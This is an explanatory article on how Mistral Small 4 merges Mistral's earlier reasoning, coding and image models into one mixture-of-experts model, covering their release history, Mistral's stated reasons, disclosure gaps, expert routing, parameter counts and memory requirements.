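# How Mistral Small 4 combines reasoning, coding and image input in one model

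## Mistral's separate models before March 2026

Mistral Small 4 is a language model that the French company Mistral AI released on 16 March 2026 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use and modify it, including commercially. *Introducing Mistral Small 4* (Mistral AI, 2026) describes it as the company's first model to unify three earlier lines: Magistral for reasoning, Pixtral for images and Devstral for coding agents. Users can turn long reasoning off ("none") or on ("high") for each request with the reasoning_effort setting.

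Before March 2026, anyone who wanted reasoning, coding and image input from Mistral had to use several models. How much Mistral had to combine depends on how different those models were, and some of them had become fairly similar by the end of 2025.

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Mistral Small 4 has 119 billion parameters, and most of the models described below have 24 billion. A checkpoint is a saved set of parameters. Mistral publishes many of its checkpoints as open-weight models, which anyone can download and run under the licence's terms. It keeps others on its own servers and sells access to them.

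Training has two broad stages. First, the model learns to predict the next token in very large collections of text, which teaches it a great deal about language and the world but doesn't make it a dependable assistant. The second stage, post-training, teaches it to follow instructions, reason or use tools. In some post-training, the model learns to imitate good examples. In another kind, called reinforcement learning, it attempts a task many times and the training procedure adjusts it towards the attempts that score well.

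Mistral's small specialized models diverged in post-training. The company started both the first open Magistral and the first Devstral from the same model, Mistral Small 3.1, according to their model cards (the descriptions that accompany the downloads), Mistral AI's *Magistral Small 1.0* and *Devstral Small 1.0*.

### The four lines

Mistral Small is the general-purpose line. A 22-billion-parameter version from September 2024 came under a research licence that allowed self-hosting only for non-commercial purposes, according to Mistral AI's *AI in abundance* (2024). Mistral Small 3 followed on 30 January 2025 with 24 billion parameters and the more permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Mistral released it both as a pretrained checkpoint and as an instruct model, which is trained to answer requests directly, without first writing out long reasoning. In *Mistral Small 3* (2025), Mistral AI aimed it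 at the "80%" of tasks that need solid language skills and instruction following with very little delay. The company had used no reinforcement learning on it and suggested that others build reasoning on top. It also promised its own models with stronger reasoning "in the coming weeks", but its first reasoning model didn't arrive until June.

Version 3.1, released on 17 March 2025, added image understanding and could take in up to 128,000 tokens at once. By then, outsiders had already acted on the suggestion about reasoning. Mistral AI's *Mistral Small 3.1* (2025) points to DeepHermes 24B, a reasoning model that the group Nous Research had built on Small 3. The last version before Small 4 was Mistral Small 3.2, which LLM Stats' *Mistral Small 3.2 24B Instruct* dates to 20 June 2025. Mistral calls it a minor update in a description reproduced in Red Hat AI's *Mistral-Small-3.2-24B-Instruct-2506*.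 It followed precise instructions better and fell into endless repetition less often.

Magistral is Mistral's line of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before giving an answer. Mistral's example for Magistral is a puzzle in which 2, 5, 6 and 3 must each be used once to make 24. An instruct model has to answer more or less immediately, while a reasoning model can write out different combinations until it reaches (6 ÷ 2) × (5 + 3). This takes more time and computing power. Axios' *Mistral debuts its first reasoning models* (2025) describes the general idea as improving accuracy by using more computation when answering, at a time when building ever-larger models was bringing smaller gains.

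Mistral released the first Magistral models, Small and Medium, on 10 June 2025. Magistral Small had 24 billion parameters and an Apache 2.0 licence. Magistral Medium was stronger, but Mistral did not release its weights or state its size. Mistral AI's *Magistral* (2025) recommended the pair for legal research, financial forecasting, software development and storytelling, so they were specialists in a way of working more than in a subject. The last versions, Magistral Small 1.2 and Medium 1.2, appeared on 18 September 2025. The blogger Simon Willison (2025) noted the next day that Mistral had released them quietly and that Medium was still not open-weight.

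Devstral is Mistral's line of models for coding agents, which work through a software task in many steps, reading files, running commands and editing code. Mistral developed the first Devstral with All Hands AI, a company that makes software for running such agents. The launch post, *Devstral* (Wang and Neubig, 2025), contrasts the model with ordinary language models, which are good at writing a standalone function but struggle when the work depends on how the parts of a large codebase fit together. In an example from the model card, Devstral was asked to check how much of a codebase its tests covered and to plot the result. It looked through the files, installed what the tests needed, ran them and then wrote the code for the charts.

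That first Devstral had 24 billion parameters and an Apache 2.0 licence. TestingCatalog's *Devstral from Mistral AI tops open source benchmarks for agentic tasks* (2025) dates it to 21 May 2025, although All Hands AI dated its own post 20 May. The Decoder's *Mistral says its latest coding model beats Gemini 2.5 Pro* describes the two models that followed in July, the open Devstral Small 1.1 and Devstral Medium, which Mistral offered through its API, the interface that lets other programs send requests to its servers.

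The last generation came on 9 December 2025, three months before Small 4, when Mistral AI announced Devstral 2, with 123 billion parameters, and Devstral Small 2, with 24 billion (Mistral AI, *Introducing*, 2025). Devstral Small 2 kept the Apache licence. Devstral 2 had a modified version of the permissive MIT licence. The modification withholds all rights from companies with more than $20 million in monthly revenue (Willison, *Devstral 2*, 2025).

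Pixtral, the image-input line, was the shortest-lived. Mistral announced Pixtral 12B on 17 September 2024 under Apache 2.0. It combined a 12-billion-parameter language model, based on the company's earlier Mistral Nemo, with a new 400-million-parameter vision encoder, which converts images into a form the language model can read. Mistral AI's *Announcing Pixtral 12B* (2024) describes it as a drop-in replacement for Nemo, meant to perform no worse on text. The second and last Pixtral model, Pixtral Large, followed on 18 November 2024. Mistral AI's *Pixtral Large* (2024) gives its size as 124 billion parameters. Mistral offered it under a research licence, with a separate licence for commercial use.

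| Line | Made for | First version | Last version before Small 4 | Licence | Image input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3 series | Direct answers, general use | Small 3, 30 January 2025, 24B | Small 3.2, 20 June 2025, 24B | Apache 2.0 | From 3.1 |
| Magistral Small | Reasoning | 1.0, 10 June 2025, 24B | 1.2, 18 September 2025, 24B | Apache 2.0 | From 1.2 |
| Magistral Medium | Reasoning | 1.0, 10 June 2025, no size given | 1.2, 18 September 2025, no size given | Not open-weight | From 1.2 |
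| Devstral, small models | Coding agents | Devstral Small 1.0, 21 May 2025, 24B | Devstral Small 2, 9 December 2025, 24B | Apache 2.0 | From Small 2 |
| Devstral, larger models | Coding agents | Devstral Medium 1.0, July 2025, no size given | Devstral 2, 9 December 2025, 123B | API only, then modified MIT | None |
| Pixtral | Images together with text | Pixtral 12B, 17 September 2024, 12B plus encoder | Pixtral Large, 18 November 2024, 124B | Apache 2.0, then research or commercial licence | Always |

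(B stands for billion parameters.)

### How far the lines already overlapped

Mistral added image input to its other model lines one at a time. Mistral Small gained it in March 2025, four months after the last Pixtral model, and seems to use Pixtral's design for reading images. Hugging Face's *Mistral 3* (2025), part of the documentation for Transformers, a library for running models, gives a Pixtral configuration as the default for the image component of Small 3.1.

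The specialist models took longer to gain image input. Mistral built the first Devstral from Small 3.1 but removed the vision encoder before training, which made the model text-only. Devstral Small 1.1 was text-only for the same reason, according to Mistral AI's *Devstral Small 1.1*. Magistral gained image input with version 1.2, and the company listed the vision encoder first among the changes in Mistral AI's *Magistral Small 1.2*. Mistral doesn't seem to have regarded images as central to the model, though. It left the encoder out of a compressed edition meant for personal computers, explaining in Mistral AI's *Magistral Small 2509 GGUF* that "our recommended usage does not involve multimodality" (the use of images as well as text).

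In December 2025, Mistral announced that Devstral Small 2 accepted images and could power agents that use them. The larger, 123-billion-parameter model accepted only text, according to NVIDIA's *Devstral-2-123B-Instruct-2512* (2025). On that model's Hugging Face discussion page, *Devstral-2-123B-Instruct-2512*, a user complained that its standard instructions described it as having vision abilities although the download included no vision encoder.

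Before Small 4, Mistral's newest 24-billion-parameter instruct, reasoning and coding models could all read images, but among the small models only Magistral offered long reasoning. The hosting company mittwald states in *Devstral-Small-2-24B-Instruct-2512* that the coding model does not support reasoning, and Mistral Small 3.2 was an instruct model.

This history probably explains why Mistral's descriptions of Small 4 list different models. The announcement first names Magistral, Pixtral and Devstral, but a later passage names Magistral, Devstral and Mistral Small. The model card, Mistral AI's *Mistral Small 4 119B A6B*, lists three families: Instruct, Reasoning ("previously called Magistral") and Devstral. It leaves out Pixtral and mentions image input only as a feature.

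Mistral gives no reason for the difference in either text. The simplest explanation is that the opening lists abilities under their best-known brand names, while the card lists the model families that were still current. By March 2026 the newest Pixtral was sixteen months old, and the instruct family had accepted images for a year. If so, Mistral had no separate image model left to merge, and the new part of Small 4 was a single checkpoint that could answer directly, reason at length and work as a coding agent.

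### What it took to use separate models

People who used Mistral's own services had to choose between its separate models. In September 2024, users of Le Chat, Mistral's chat application, who wanted to ask about a picture selected Pixtral from a list of models and then uploaded the image. Le Chat later gained a "Think mode" that used Magistral. Developers who used the API named a model in every request. Based on the version list in ChangeRadar's *Mistral*, a page that tracks changes to AI services, the models available at the start of 2026 included mistral-small-2506, magistral-small-2509, devstral-2512 and pixtral-large-2411.

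Before Mistral's coding and reasoning models accepted images, a single job could require more than one model. Suppose that in July 2025 a developer had a screenshot of a broken web page and the code behind it. Mistral Small 3.2 could read the screenshot. Devstral Small 1.1 was the model for finding and changing the faulty code, and Magistral Small 1.1 might have worked out a difficult cause, but both accepted only text. The developer would have had to get a description of the screenshot from Mistral Small 3.2 and paste it into one of the other models.

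A business could automate the choice with a router, a program that passes each request to the model that seems to suit it. But the router has to choose before anyone knows how hard the request is. A tricky question sent to the instruct model may get a quick wrong answer, while a trivial one sent to Magistral makes the user wait for unnecessary reasoning. And when a chat about a bug turns into a request to fix it, the router has to switch to the coding model, which must process the whole conversation from the beginning.

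The models also needed different settings and instructions. Mistral recommended a temperature of 0.7 for Magistral Small 1.2 and 0.2 for the Devstral 2 models (temperature controls how random the choice of each token is). It also strongly advised giving Magistral instructions to draft its thoughts before answering. None of this was hard, but developers had to keep track of it for each model and check it again with every new version. The licences differed too. A large company could run Mistral Small, Magistral Small and Devstral Small 2 on its own machines without asking permission, but it needed an agreement with Mistral to run Devstral 2 or Pixtral Large, and it couldn't download Magistral Medium at all.

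Hosting several models also took memory. The files for the first Magistral Small and Devstral Small store each parameter in two bytes, so each model's 24 billion parameters take up about 48 gigabytes. Keeping an instruct model, a reasoning model and a coding model of that size loaded at once takes roughly 144 gigabytes, plus the memory needed to process requests. Someone with less memory could load one model at a time but would have to wait at every switch.

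Mistral AI promised that Small 4 users would have "no need to switch between specialized models". They still choose between a quick answer and a slow one, but with a setting on one model. Whether the merger saves hardware is less clear, because Small 4 is about five times the size of each 24-billion-parameter model it replaces. Mistral had advertised those models as small enough, once compressed, to run on a single consumer graphics card or a Mac with 32 gigabytes of memory, but its stated minimum for Small 4 is data-centre equipment, such as one NVIDIA DGX B200 server. The merger could simplify the setup of a company that already ran several models on such machines, but it offered little to a hobbyist who only wanted Devstral on a home computer.

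## What Mistral says about how and why it merged them

In its launch announcement, Mistral explains the merger by its benefits to customers, who no longer have to switch between models and have only one to build into their software. The company also argues that a hybrid model, which can answer either directly or after long reasoning, gives more accuracy for its cost. On launch day, its developer account wrote "One model to do it all" in a post that appears in TestingCatalog's *Mistral releases Mistral Small 4 model under Apache 2.0 licence*.

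Mistral's claim that a merged model is more convenient is plausible, and Tessl (2026), a software company's blog, made the same point a day later. The cost argument needs more care because most of Mistral's figures for it don't measure the effect of merging.

Mistral reports that Small 4 completes a request in 40% less time than Mistral Small 3 on servers set up for speed, and handles three times as many requests per second on servers set up for volume. Small 4 is a mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel sub-networks, so it uses about 6 billion of its 119 billion parameters for each token, while Mistral Small 3 uses all 24 billion of its parameters. This difference probably explains most of the speed-up, which Mistral could have achieved without merging the models by giving separate instruct and reasoning models the same design.

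In the announcement, Mistral also cites the length of answers as evidence. Shorter answers arrive sooner and cost less, because providers charge by the token. On AA-LCR, a test of reasoning over long documents, Mistral reports that Small 4 scored 0.72 with answers of about 1,600 characters, while Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba needed 5,800 to 6,100 characters for similar scores. Mistral doesn't claim a similar saving over its own specialist models. It describes the reasoning mode as about as wordy as Magistral, and the direct mode as having the same chat style as Mistral Small 3.2.

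A hybrid can save money if its users turn on reasoning only for the requests that need it. In Mistral's tests, according to the technology news site VentureBeat, the model's output was 2,100 characters long with reasoning off and 18,700 with it on. At Mistral's launch price of $0.60 per million output tokens, and assuming four characters per token, a million answers would cost about $315 with reasoning off and $2,800 with it on, not counting the input. A company that turned reasoning on for one request in ten would pay about $560 for the same million answers. It could save the same amount with two separate models at the same prices, but only if a router sent each request to the right one.

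### Lample's account

In an interview with the podcast Latent Space, published on 30 March 2026, Mistral's co-founder and chief scientist Guillaume Lample gave the fullest explanation of how the merger came about. The interview was for the launch of Voxtral TTS, a text-to-speech model, and the hosts spent only a few minutes on Small 4. Two machine-made transcripts garble some of his words but match on the main points.

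According to Lample, different teams at Mistral had built the general instruct model, Devstral and Magistral as separate models, and Pixtral had been separate too. Normally, one team builds a model for one capability, and Mistral merges that work into the main model once it is mature enough. Small 4 was the first release to merge all of these models into one. Some work seems to have missed the release, and Lample expected a later version to be much better, apparently at coding or at using outside tools.

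On this account, the specialists were intermediate results that Mistral released while it worked towards a combined model, not a separate approach that it later decided was a mistake.

Lample described the same approach in audio. Mistral began with transcription, which its customers wanted most, then moved to speech generation, and thought it important to improve each capability separately before combining them. Working this way lets a team experiment on its own model without checking how each change affects other teams' work, and it gives customers something useful before the combined model is ready.

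The history of image input fits Lample's account well, since Mistral released no more Pixtral models once Mistral Small could read images. The history of reasoning and coding fits it less well. Mistral launched Magistral and Devstral as separate products with their own names, version numbers and recommended uses, and Magistral had its own technical report. When Mistral retired Magistral Small 1.0 on 30 November 2025, its documentation listed another Magistral, version 1.2, as the replacement. Mistral also released a new generation of Devstral only three months before Small 4. Even in the Small 4 announcement, it called Magistral, Pixtral and Devstral its "flagship models", an unusual term for intermediate results.

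Mistral seems to have started dropping the Magistral name in late 2025, while it was still releasing reasoning models as separate checkpoints. On 2 December, it released Ministral 3, a family of smaller models. Mistral AI's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) lists separate instruct and reasoning versions of the 3-billion-parameter size. The reasoning version was called "Reasoning", which is also what Mistral AI's model card for Small 4 calls the former Magistral family.

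None of this contradicts Lample, since a company can sell a model while planning to merge it into another, and has little reason to tell customers that their new model is temporary. As chief scientist, he is also well placed to know how Mistral's teams divide their work. But he was speaking two weeks after the merger, when it was easy to see the earlier releases as steps towards it. His account is good evidence of how Mistral worked in 2026, but weaker evidence that it already planned in mid-2025 to merge Magistral and Devstral into Mistral Small.

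Lample also didn't explain what merging involves technically. Mistral might have averaged the parameters of several models, trained one model to imitate the others, or trained a single model on data that the separate teams had collected. Lample described adding the abilities Mistral wanted next, such as legal work and computer-aided design, as finding data, processing it and including it, which suggests training on combined data. However, he was talking about future models, and the transcripts are especially unclear at this point.

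Lample also said that training a model to reason about mathematics helps it to reason about code, which suggests a technical reason for combining capabilities. If so, separate reasoning and coding teams are partly teaching the same skill, and one model could benefit from both teams' work. But Lample was discussing Leanstral, a model for writing formal mathematical proofs that Mistral released on the same day as Small 4, and he didn't offer this as a reason for the merger. Mistral AI's *Leanstral* lists Small 4 as the model's base, so the company was already building a new specialized model from the merged one.

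### When a separate model is cheaper

When one of the hosts asked where the merging would end, Lample answered that merging makes no sense for some jobs. A model with 1 to 3 billion parameters can transcribe speech essentially as well as a large one, at a far lower cost, so Mistral keeps a separate model for transcription.

About fifteen minutes earlier, he had made a broader case for specialized models. He told Latent Space that other companies tend to offer one very general model, which is expensive and makes a customer with a single task pay for many capabilities they don't need. Mistral wanted to offer efficient models for particular uses alongside its general ones.

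This is compatible with the case for Small 4. Combining these abilities in one model helps users of a coding agent, which has to follow instructions, reason about errors and sometimes look at a screenshot, often within one session. It doesn't help someone who only wants to transcribe phone calls.

Voxtral TTS has components of 3.4 billion, 390 million and 300 million parameters, according to Mistral AI's *Voxtral TTS*, or about 4.1 billion in total. Small 4 has 29 times as many. The gap in computation is much narrower, because Small 4 uses only about 6 billion parameters per token, but a server normally has to keep all 119 billion in memory. A company with a steady flow of varied requests can spread the cost of that memory over all of them, while one with a single narrow task would pay mostly for abilities it never uses.

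For spoken questions that are hard to answer, Lample suggested using a small model to convert the speech to text and a large one to work out the reply. He didn't rule out building audio into the large model. His colleague Pavan Kumar Reddy, who leads Mistral's audio research, seemed to want to keep that option open. Reddy's team had added speech generation to an ordinary language model, partly to make it easier to handle text and audio in one model later.

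Mistral's work for individual customers complicates the economics further. Lample said that some companies build a prototype on a closed model, then find it too expensive to use at full scale. Mistral can sometimes give them a cheaper model, trained further on their own data, that does the job better at a tenth of the cost. Another customer wanted a small model for cars that could understand speech and operate functions without an internet connection. A 119-billion-parameter model is too large for that, whatever abilities it combines. But Lample also said that customers dislike giving their data to one supplier for code and another for audio. That favours a company that covers many tasks, though it can do so with several models.

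Merging has drawbacks for Mistral too. Teams that could have released separate models as each was ready now share one release date, and late work has to wait for the next version. A change that improves coding may weaken another ability, so the company has to test every ability again. In return, it has fewer models to serve, document and support. Mistral has published no figures on any of this, so outsiders can't tell whether merging saves it money.

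### Outside reactions

VentureBeat presented Small 4 as a chance for businesses to simplify their systems, but it also quoted a more sceptical view from Rob May, the chief executive of Neurometric, a marketplace for small language models. May thought Small 4 could compete technically and praised its flexible design, but he worried that the growing number of small models was fragmenting the market. He said Mistral's bigger problem was that "it has to overcome market confusion", because businesses test only a few models and Mistral first has to be well known enough for its models to be among them.

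The merger leaves fewer models to compare for someone who has already settled on Mistral, but May was talking about the choice among different developers' models. Someone making that choice still has to weigh Small 4 against Qwen, Claude Haiku and many others, and the merger has added one more general-purpose model to the list. May has an interest in stressing this difficulty because his business depends on companies finding the choice hard, but Mistral's announcement doesn't really address his point.

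Customers who had chosen Mistral Small because it fitted on their own computers could easily have misread the name Small 4. Willison called it a big release "despite the name" and noted that the download was 242 gigabytes. One of the Latent Space hosts recalled running an early Mistral model with 7 billion parameters on a laptop and asked what "small" now meant. Lample replied that it referred to the number of active parameters, those used for each token, and admitted that Mistral could have called the model Medium.

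The other host wondered how far the strategy would go. He thought OpenAI had moved away from its original idea for GPT-4o, a single model that takes in and produces every kind of media, but that Mistral might still build such a model.

### What Mistral has not disclosed

Mistral has published Small 4's parameters but not the method that produced them. This is a little surprising, because Lample told Latent Space that the company releases detailed technical reports to help other researchers, and gave Magistral's as an example. Ten days after Small 4 came out, Mistral published Liu, Tacnet and colleagues' *Voxtral TTS* (2026), a paper on its new speech model. As of December 2026, it doesn't appear to have published one on Small 4.

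Mistral has an established policy of keeping such details private. The *Mistral Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, quotes a help page on which the company lists what it keeps proprietary, including "the training logic for models and the datasets used in training". NVIDIA, which offers Small 4 through its own service, states on its model card that the training data consists of text and images. The card lists everything else about the data as "undisclosed", including how Mistral collected and labelled it.

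The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026. AIAL, an AI accountability lab in Dublin, collects these summaries and grades them from A+ to F. Its *GPAI Training Transparency* gives Mistral's summary for Small 4 a C for both transparency and usefulness. The lab found no summaries for Devstral 2 or Devstral Small, although its preliminary view is that both need one.

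Such summaries describe training data and reveal little about training methods. Mistral's summary for the 3-billion-parameter Ministral 3 says the company used more than 10 trillion tokens of text and between a million and a billion images. The sources include Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), data from users who hadn't opted out, and material generated by other models, among them Mistral Small 3.1 and Mistral Medium 3. AIAL's *Ministral 3 3B* (2026) criticizes the descriptions for being less detailed than the official template requires and Mistral for not listing the websites it crawled. A better summary could show which models had supplied training text, but it still wouldn't explain how Mistral taught one model to do the work of several.

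Neither the announcement nor the model card says whether Mistral trained Small 4 from scratch or started from an earlier model, or whether it used the parameters or outputs of Magistral and Devstral. Mistral also hasn't said in what order it taught the abilities, or how much computing power the training took. It hasn't compared Small 4 with specialist models of the same size and design, trained on the same data. That comparison would be the most direct test of its case for merging, because it would separate the effect of combining the abilities from the effect of having a newer and larger network.

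## What the released files show about the network

Mistral hasn't explained how it trained Small 4, but anyone can examine the finished network. The download contains the parameters and a configuration file with the network's dimensions, and other developers have written code that follows the same design. From these, readers can work out what happens to each token, where the 119 billion parameters are and how much memory they need. The design also shows that "mixture of experts" doesn't mean that some of the experts are Magistral and others are Devstral.

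The dimensions used here are default values from NVIDIA's *nemo_automodel.components.models.mistral4.configuration*, part of its software for training models. The configuration file in a download can override them. However, *mistralai/Mistral-Small-4-119B-2603*, a guide to running Small 4 with the open-source server program vLLM, gives the same numbers of experts. The layers and widths also imply a total parameter count almost exactly equal to the one Mistral reports.

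### The path of one token

Suppose a developer writes "Fix the bug in this function" and the model has reached the token "bug". The model has a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens and stores a vector, a list of 4,096 numbers, for each one. It looks up the vector for "bug" and passes it through 36 layers. Each layer has an attention stage followed by an expert stage, and each stage adds its result to the vector.

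Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. The word "bug" could mean an insect, but the word "Fix" before it makes a software fault more likely. Each layer has 32 attention heads that work in parallel. Each head computes a "query" for the current token and a "key" for each earlier one, and scores how well they match. It then combines information from the earlier tokens, called their "values", giving more weight to tokens with higher scores.

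The model uses the keys and values again for every new token, so it keeps them in memory. With 32 heads, and 128 numbers for each key and each value, storing them in full would take 8,192 numbers per token in every layer. NVIDIA's *nemo_automodel.components.models.mistral4.model* describes Small 4's attention as a variant of the design in DeepSeek V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. This design saves memory by storing a compressed summary from which the model can recover the keys and values. With NVIDIA's default dimensions, the summary has 256 numbers, plus 64 for the token's position, or 320 per token in each layer.

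This memory saving matters most for long documents. Small 4 can handle up to 262,144 tokens at once, a context length usually written as 256K. At two bytes per number, a conversation of that length takes about 6 gigabytes of memory on top of the parameters. Storing the full keys and values would take about 155 gigabytes, more than the model itself takes at 8 bits per parameter.

The configuration allows about a million positions, but according to vLLM, Mistral recommends stopping at 256K. YaRN, a method for adapting a model's position system to longer texts, produces the larger number by multiplying a base length of 8,192 tokens by 128. The short base suggests that Mistral trained the network on shorter texts first and extended it later, though the setting is weak evidence about training.

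### How the router chooses experts

After attention, the vector for "bug" reaches the expert stage. An expert is a small network that takes in a vector of 4,096 numbers and returns another of the same length. Each layer has 128 routed experts and one shared expert. Every token uses four of the routed experts and the shared one.

A router chooses the four experts. It is a table of learned numbers that produces one score for each expert from the token's current vector. NanoCode012 (2026), in *feat*, implemented the procedure for Axolotl, a tool for training existing models further, on the day Small 4 came out. The first step turns the scores s into positive numbers p that add up to 1:

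pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(s₁₂₈))

The router then picks the four experts with the highest values of p. It divides each value by the sum of the four to get weights, g, that again add up to 1. If the highest values are 0.20, 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04, their sum is 0.40 and the weights are 0.50, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10.

The four chosen experts and the shared expert all process the same vector, x. If a, b, c and d are the chosen experts, the result of the stage is:

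y = E_shared(x) + g_a E_a(x) + g_b E_b(x) + g_c E_c(x) + g_d E_d(x)

The layer adds y to the token's vector and passes the result to the next layer, which has its own router and its own 128 experts. After the last layer, the output layer turns the vector into a score for each of the 131,072 possible next tokens. To write an answer, the software chooses one of these tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

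The Axolotl code can also divide the experts into groups, rank each group by the sum of its two highest values of p, and consider only the experts in the best groups. Small 4 may or may not use this step. NVIDIA's defaults specify eight groups of 16 and keep only one, so all four experts would come from the same 16. That would cut the possible combinations in each layer from about 10.7 million to 14,560. Mistral doesn't mention groups in its announcement or model card. Grouping adds no parameters, so the parameter count can't show whether Small 4 uses it.

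### Why no expert is Magistral or Devstral

Mistral says that Small 4 combines several specialist models and contains 128 experts. The old coding and reasoning models are not separate groups of experts within the network, and the router does not send each request to one group or the other.

In every layer, the router chooses experts for each token rather than for the whole request. Each token uses four routed experts in each of 36 layers, for a total of 144. The next token may use a different set, even if both belong to the same line of code. Expert 17 in the first layer and expert 17 in the second are separate networks with separate parameters. The model has 4,608 routed experts in all.

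The router has no information about product lines either, because its only input is the token's current vector. The reasoning setting affects the router only indirectly, by changing the text that the model receives. *Mixture of Experts (MoEs) in Transformers*, a general introduction to the design, explains that an expert is a sub-network that learns from data, and that nobody designates one as a "math expert" or a "code expert".

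Some experts may still have become more useful for code than for other text, since training adjusts the router and the experts together and nothing in the design prevents this. Anyone with suitable hardware could test this by running code, mathematics and ordinary conversation through the model and recording which experts the router selects. But even if an expert handled mostly code, that wouldn't show that its parameters came from Devstral.

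### Where the parameters are

Each expert consists of three tables of parameters. Two of them each convert the 4,096 incoming numbers into a list of 2,048. The expert passes one list through a simple function, multiplies it by the other, and uses the third table to turn the result back into 4,096 numbers. One expert therefore has 3 × 4,096 × 2,048 parameters, or about 25.2 million. Across 36 layers with 128 routed experts each, that comes to about 116 billion parameters, or 97% of the model.

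| Part of the text network | Parameters stored | Parameters counted as active |
|---|---|---|
| Routed experts | 116.0 billion | 3.6 billion |
| Shared experts | 0.9 billion | 0.9 billion |
| Attention | 1.0 billion | 1.0 billion |
| Routers | 0.02 billion | 0.02 billion |
| Input table and output layer | 1.1 billion | 1.1 billion |
| Total | 119.0 billion | 6.6 billion |

Mistral AI's model card gives a more exact total of 119.4 billion parameters. That leaves about 0.4 billion for the parts that process images, which is the size of the vision encoder in the original Pixtral. This match is good evidence that NVIDIA's default layers and widths apply to the released model, because a single extra layer would have added more than 3 billion parameters.

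Mistral gives different figures for the number of active parameters. The launch announcement gives 6 billion, or 8 billion "including embedding and output layers" (the embedding layer is the table that converts input tokens into vectors). The model card and the documentation page *Mistral Small 4* (Mistral AI, 2026) give 6.5 billion.

Much of the difference depends on which parameters one counts. The attention, the routers, the shared experts and the four chosen experts in each layer have 5.6 billion parameters, which rounds to 6 billion. Adding the input table and the output layer gives 6.6 billion. Adding the output layer and the vision encoder to the 5.6 billion, without the input table, gives 6.5 billion. That is the figure on the model card, although Mistral doesn't say how it counted. One reason to leave out the input table is that the model reads only one row of it for each token.

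The 8 billion figure is harder to explain, because the input table and the output layer together have only 1.1 billion parameters. Someone may have added those 1.1 billion to a figure that already included them, which would give about 7.7 billion. Whichever number is right, Small 4 uses between 5% and 7% of its parameters for each token.

### How images join the text

The image parts of Small 4 follow Pixtral's design. NVIDIA's code connects a Pixtral vision encoder, a projector and the text network. The encoder divides an image into squares of 14 by 14 pixels, called patches, and accepts images of up to 1,540 by 1,540 pixels.

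Suppose the developer attaches a 1,400 by 840 pixel screenshot of a broken web page. The encoder treats it as a grid of 100 by 60 patches and produces one vector for each patch, or 6,000 in total. The software then merges neighbouring patches to save space. According to Hugging Face, Mistral's image models in the Transformers library halve the grid in each direction by default, which would leave 1,500 vectors. The projector converts each of these into a vector of 4,096 numbers, the same length as the vector for a text token.

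The input text contains placeholder tokens where the image belongs, and the software replaces their vectors with the ones from the projector. Image and text vectors then pass through the same 36 layers, and the same routers assign them to experts from the same set. When the model processes the word "button" in the developer's question, attention can draw on both the part of the screenshot where the button appears and the code that creates it. A text-only coding model would have to rely on a description of the screenshot and would miss anything the description left out.

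Images also take up part of the context. With the default merging, the largest image the encoder accepts becomes 3,025 vectors, a little over 1% of the 262,144 positions. A user could include dozens of full-size screenshots or scanned pages in one request and still have room for long text.

### Memory and the minimum machine

A server normally keeps all the experts in memory because the router can't choose a token's experts in a layer until the token reaches that layer, and the next token may need different ones. Fetching experts from disk each time would be very slow.

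A parameter's memory use depends on the precision at which the software stores it. Sixteen bits are two bytes, so a billion parameters take 2 gigabytes at 16 bits, 1 gigabyte at 8 bits and half a gigabyte at 4 bits.

| Models held in memory | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One earlier 24-billion-parameter model | 48 GB | 24 GB | 12 GB |
| Three such models | 144 GB | 72 GB | 36 GB |
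| Mistral Small 4 | 239 GB | 119 GB | 60 GB |

(These figures cover the parameters only. Conversations and temporary results need additional memory.)

A company that replaces separate instruct, reasoning and coding models with Small 4 needs more memory at the same precision. Small 4 at 8 bits takes less memory than the three older models at 16 bits, but only because of the lower precision, which the company could also have used for the older models.

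The main release of Small 4 uses 8 bits for most parameters. According to vLLM's guide, the vision encoder, the projector and the output layer keep 16 bits. Mistral also offers a 4-bit version. *mistralai/Mistral-Small-4-119B-2603-NVFP4* describes it as a compressed form of the main release, made with the vLLM project and Red Hat. On its download page, Mistral AI recommends the 8-bit version for the best accuracy and warns that the 4-bit one will perform worse on long contexts. A third download is a small add-on that speeds up the model by guessing several tokens ahead, which the full network then checks.

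Given these sizes, the 242-gigabyte download that Willison reported looks odd. At 16 bits, 119 billion parameters would take up about that much space, but NanoCode012, who had to convert the model to 16 bits before training it further, noted on launch day that Mistral had released it only in 8-bit form. Most likely, the download contained every parameter twice, perhaps in two file formats for different programs. If the input table is also stored at 16 bits, one 8-bit copy takes about 121 gigabytes, and two copies take 242. A user would then need to load only one copy.

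Mistral's announcement gives the minimum hardware as "4x NVIDIA HGX H100, 2x NVIDIA HGX H200, or 1x NVIDIA DGX B200". Read literally, that is far more than a 121-gigabyte model needs, because HGX and DGX are NVIDIA's names for systems that contain several graphics processors (GPUs). A DGX B200 has eight, with more than 1,400 gigabytes of memory in total. Mistral probably meant four H100 GPUs, two H200s or one B200, which have roughly 320, 282 and 180 gigabytes of memory respectively. The launch command on Mistral's model card splits the network across two GPUs, and NVIDIA's model card reports tests on one, two and four.

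vLLM gives similar advice. It recommends two H200 or two B200 processors for the 8-bit version, and a single B200 for the 4-bit version if the user accepts a shorter context. If two H200s run out of memory at the full context length, it suggests lowering the limit to 131,072 or 65,536 tokens. One full-length conversation needs only about 6 gigabytes, but its example settings let the server handle up to 128 requests at the same time.

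Small 4 can run on a home computer with at least 65 gigabytes of memory, according to *mistral-small-4*, a page from LM Studio, which makes software for running models on personal computers. That fits the estimate of 60 gigabytes at 4 bits and leaves about 5 gigabytes for everything else. It is about twice the memory of the 32-gigabyte Macs that could run the earlier models.

Someone with a 128-gigabyte desktop computer might prefer Small 4 to a 24-billion-parameter model because Small 4 should generate text faster, as long as the whole model fits in memory. Personal computers running these models often spend most of their time reading parameters from memory. At 4 bits per parameter, the computer reads about 12 gigabytes for each token with a 24-billion-parameter model and about 3 with Small 4. People with less memory had good reason to keep using the older specialized models.

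### What the design reveals about the training

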